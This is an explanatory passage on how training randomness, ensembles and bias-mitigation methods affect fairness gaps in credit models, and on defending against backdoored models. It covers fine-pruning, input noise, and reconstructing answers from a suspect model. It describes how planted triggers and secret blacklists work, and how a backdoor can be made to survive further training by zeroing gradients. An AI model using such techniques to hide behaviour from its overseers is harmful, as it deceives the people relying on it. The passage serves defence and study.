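With 15,000 records and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, this is about 0.013, which changes anyone's predicted chance of repayment by at most a third of a percentage point. Deleting one other person's record can therefore change the decision only for applicants very close to the threshold. If 1,500 records are deleted, however, the same calculation allows a change large enough to reverse almost any decision.

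### Averaging several runs

A bank that wants to use a neural network can train it several times with different seeds and combine the results. If the gap varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, the average gap over $k$ independent runs has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Bias common to all the runs, such as bias from the data, does not shrink.

The figures below use the earlier recipe, whose gaps average 6 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The last column shows what a developer could expect after making 50 such combinations and keeping the one with the smallest gap.

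| Runs combined | Standard deviation | Range containing 95% of gaps | Expected smallest of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4.7 to 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 5.7 to 6.3 | 5.7 |

Averaging makes the result more predictable but leaves the expected gap at 6 points. It also means that selecting seeds reduces the gap much less. With 25 runs per combination, a developer would have to train 1,250 models to lower the gap by about 0.7 points.

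These figures are exact if the bank sends each applicant to one of the $k$ models at random, because the expected approval rate is then the average of the models' rates. But two identical applicants could get different answers, so banks would probably prefer to average the models' scores or combine their decisions by vote. The combined model's gap can then differ from the average gap.

Suppose each run approves 80% of creditworthy men and 80% of creditworthy women. Each run rejects different men, so 80% of the runs approve any given man. But all the runs approve the same 70% of women, and only a third of them approve any given woman in the other 30%. A majority vote of many runs will therefore approve nearly all the men but only about 70% of the women, a gap of about 30 points that no single run had.

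*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that combining separately trained neural networks improved performance unevenly, often favouring the group that was already better off. The networks appeared to disagree more about some groups than others, which can explain the uneven benefit. The combined models were also more sensitive to the choice of threshold. A bank therefore has to measure the gap between groups in the combined model itself, at the threshold it will use.

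Voting can also protect against a trigger if only a minority of the models contain it. If a bank buys models from three unconnected firms and only Snoogle planted a backdoor, the other two models can outvote Snoogle's. Training three models on the same poisoned data doesn't give this protection, because all of them may learn the trigger.

### Further training on trusted data

If a bank suspects that a model contains a trigger, it can keep training the model on records it trusts and hope that the hidden behaviour fades. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) explains why this may not work. The units that carry a backdoor may stay inactive on clean data, so their gradients are close to zero and SGD hardly changes them.

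The paper proposes removing the units that are least active on clean data, then training the model further on clean data. An attacker who expects the pruning can build the backdoor into units that ordinary inputs also use, but the further training can then alter those units. The paper offers no strong guarantee that the combination works, since an attacker might find starting weights from which further training leads to another backdoored model. Pruning could also affect fairness, because units that are inactive on most applications may be the ones that recognise creditworthy people in a small group, so the bank should measure the gap again afterwards.

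Pruning may reduce accuracy less than it seems to. *TARE* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a repaired model with a matching model that was never poisoned. In its main CIFAR experiment, the reported accuracy loss was 2.51 points, but only 0.02 points, give or take about 0.3, came from removing the backdoor. The loss depended on how much clean data the defender had. The researchers also found that their first program had let further training restore the pruned units, so its "pruned" network was actually just fine-tuned.

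A backdoor can also be built to survive further training. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that any network, including one with a signature backdoor, can be rewritten so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. For example, a network can contain three identical copies of a model and output their majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. A bank would notice that training had no effect, but would not learn from this how to remove the backdoor.

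Results are inconsistent even for backdoors without this protection. Choudhary and colleagues trained their image classifiers further on a few hundred clean pictures. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of nine settings, but less than 5% of the time in two others. Accuracy on ordinary pictures recovered quickly even where the trigger survived, so it could falsely suggest that the model was clean.

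*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a large American research programme that IARPA, the government's intelligence research agency, funded from 2020 and extended to removing backdoors in 2022. The report concludes that existing methods can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The researchers also found accidental triggers, which models had learned as shortcuts from their data. Some of the programme's methods could help to find and fix these.

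### Adding noise to the input

Without changing the model, a bank can make many copies of each application, add a little random noise to the numbers in each copy, and use the decision the model reaches most often. If Snoogle's trigger is in the last digits of the amount requested, adding a random sum of up to $100 will usually destroy it.

The noise has to be large compared with the trigger. Suppose the trigger moves an application a distance $\gamma$, and the bank adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each field. The share of copies that the model approves can then differ between the original and the altered application by at most

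$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. If the noise is ten times the size of the trigger, the difference is at most 4 percentage points, so the trigger can reverse only close decisions. If the two are the same size the limit is 38 points, and if the trigger is twice as large it is 68.

A bank that does not know the trigger's size cannot tell how much noise is enough. It can't just add a lot, because noise that hides a large trigger also hides real differences in income or debt. Some input fields do not allow this kind of noise at all. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax-screening model that approves fraudulent returns when the address is written in a particular way, for instance with "East" shortened to "E".

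In the other example, which is harder to deal with, the firm that built the screening model has a secret blacklist, and the model flags the people on it for an audit. If the model gives the wrong answer for every return close to a blacklisted person's, it will also be wrong on all the noisy copies of that person's return. Overall accuracy barely changes because so few people are on the list. Adding noise therefore gives some protection against small secret changes to an application, but not against a model that mistreats particular people whatever they write.

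### Computing a safe answer from a suspect model

Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on random inputs far from the input of interest and working out the answer for that input from the outputs. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs without first detecting them and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To find 38 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 38 + 71, which gives 09, and 45 − 71, which gives 74. The user then asks for 09 + 74 and gets 83, the right answer. All three replies are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common final answer makes an error very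 unlikely. The method works even if the program always gets 38 + 45 wrong.

This relies on a known relationship between the correct outputs for different inputs. Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of the fields, so that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of possible applications. To score an applicant, the bank picks two random applications on a line through the applicant's own. If they are 6 and 8 units away and the model scores them 62 and 66, the score rises by 2 per unit, and the applicant's score is 62 − 12 = 50. The bank never runs the model on the applicant's own application. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median result, in case some of the random applications also have corrupted scores.

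The bank must choose the pairs so that each application looks like a random draw from the whole population. Otherwise an attacker could corrupt the model's answers on just the few applications the bank was likely to check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their method of choosing pairs works for linear functions when the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes. The number of questions does not grow with the number of fields in an application.

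Small errors in the model's scores, however, grow considerably. If the model scores the two applications at 61 and 67 instead of 62 and 66, the applicant's score becomes 43 instead of 50. The problem gets worse with more fields, because random applications then tend to be far from the applicant and relatively close to each other. To get within $\delta$ of the correct score with $n$ fields, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 20 fields, a score accurate to 4 points requires a model that is usually accurate to 0.01 points. A refined version also uses trusted records to correct systematic errors, but the error still grows almost in proportion to the number of fields. The basic method also extends to curves described by polynomials, where errors grow even faster.

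Yes-or-no decisions need a different method. Any rule based on yes-or-no fields can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of "yes" answers in some set of fields is odd or even. A rule is "Fourier-heavy" if all its nonzero weights are large. Decision trees that check only a few fields before reaching a decision are Fourier-heavy. The bank queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights. If the correct rule is Fourier-heavy, every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, with or without a backdoor. The bank then discards the model and estimates the weights from its own trusted records.

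The result is a complete new model that does not depend on which accurate model Snoogle supplied. This removes triggers and blacklists and prevents Snoogle from choosing the most biased of several equally accurate models. It does not remove bias in the bank's own records.

The theorem requires every combination of fields to be equally common, which is not true of loan applications. For a tree that applies at most three tests to eight fields, it also requires both the tree and the suspect model to be wrong about no more than 1 person in 2,304, and nobody can predict loan repayment that accurately.

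Removing a backdoor is useful only if it takes less work than training a clean model from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method with access only to the model's outputs can achieve this for every kind of data. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the answers for other applicants don't help predict the answer for the next applicant.

Access to a model's weights does not remove this limit. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They prove that a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that a program can efficiently learn from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning. But if strong program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Large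 neural networks can imitate such programs, so a defence for neural networks in general would have to rely on something about how people train them.

More computation at decision time might still help. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task on which a defender that does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a defender with a million training examples and another thousand that it receives after seeing the input can resist attackers who have a million, whereas no fixed model trained on a million examples can resist even attackers who have about a thousand. The task is artificial, and the attacks are misleading inputs rather than planted backdoors, but the result gives a theoretical reason to consider methods that query a suspect model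 afresh for each applicant.

### Whether bias mitigation survives a new seed

Bias mitigation algorithms are designed to reduce the gap between groups directly, without anyone having to know its cause. Their guarantees usually apply to the data or the average result rather than to every trained model.

Reweighing is a simple example. In the earlier table of invented figures, 500 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women would repay, or 60% overall. To give both groups that rate, the bank counts each man who repaid as 600/500 = 1.2 people and each woman who repaid as 600/700 = 0.86. It counts men who defaulted as 0.8 and women who defaulted as 1.33. Gender and repayment are then unrelated in the weighted data, but a network trained on it may still treat men and women differently.

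Ganesh and colleagues compared training runs that used one of three mitigation methods, which were reweighing, the penalty on unequal error rates, and FairBatch, which keeps adjusting the mix of groups in each batch as the model learns. With all three, average odds still varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less. They also cite Amir and colleagues, who found that mitigation produced no statistically significant improvement on clinical texts once they accounted for randomness in training.

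A method can therefore work on average and still fail in a particular run. Suppose mitigation lowers the expected gap from 6 points to 5, and the standard deviation stays at 1.5. If a bank trains one model with the method and one without, the mitigated model will have the larger gap about 32% of the time. The bank would need about 36 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard significance test. A paper that compares one run of each provides little evidence about the method.

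Adjusting the approval thresholds after training is less exposed to this problem. The bank can set a threshold for each group so that their true positive rates match, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. It sets the thresholds for the model it will use and resets them whenever it retrains. The remaining error comes mainly from the sample. If the bank sets the women's threshold using 500 creditworthy women and aims to approve 80% of them, the true rate could easily be 3.5 points higher or lower. This approach also requires the bank to use gender in its decisions, which lending law may forbid.

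EqualOrder, the training order that narrowed the gap in one epoch, has the opposite weakness. Its effect comes from the most recent training batches, so another epoch in random order would probably undo it.

Mitigation lowers the expected gap and averaging reduces the variation around it, so the two can be used together. If the bank in the example combines 25 runs with mitigation, and separately combines 25 without, the chance that the mitigated combination has the larger gap is about 1%, compared with 32% for single runs. This assumes that combining runs averages their gaps, which the bank would have to check because voting can favour one group.
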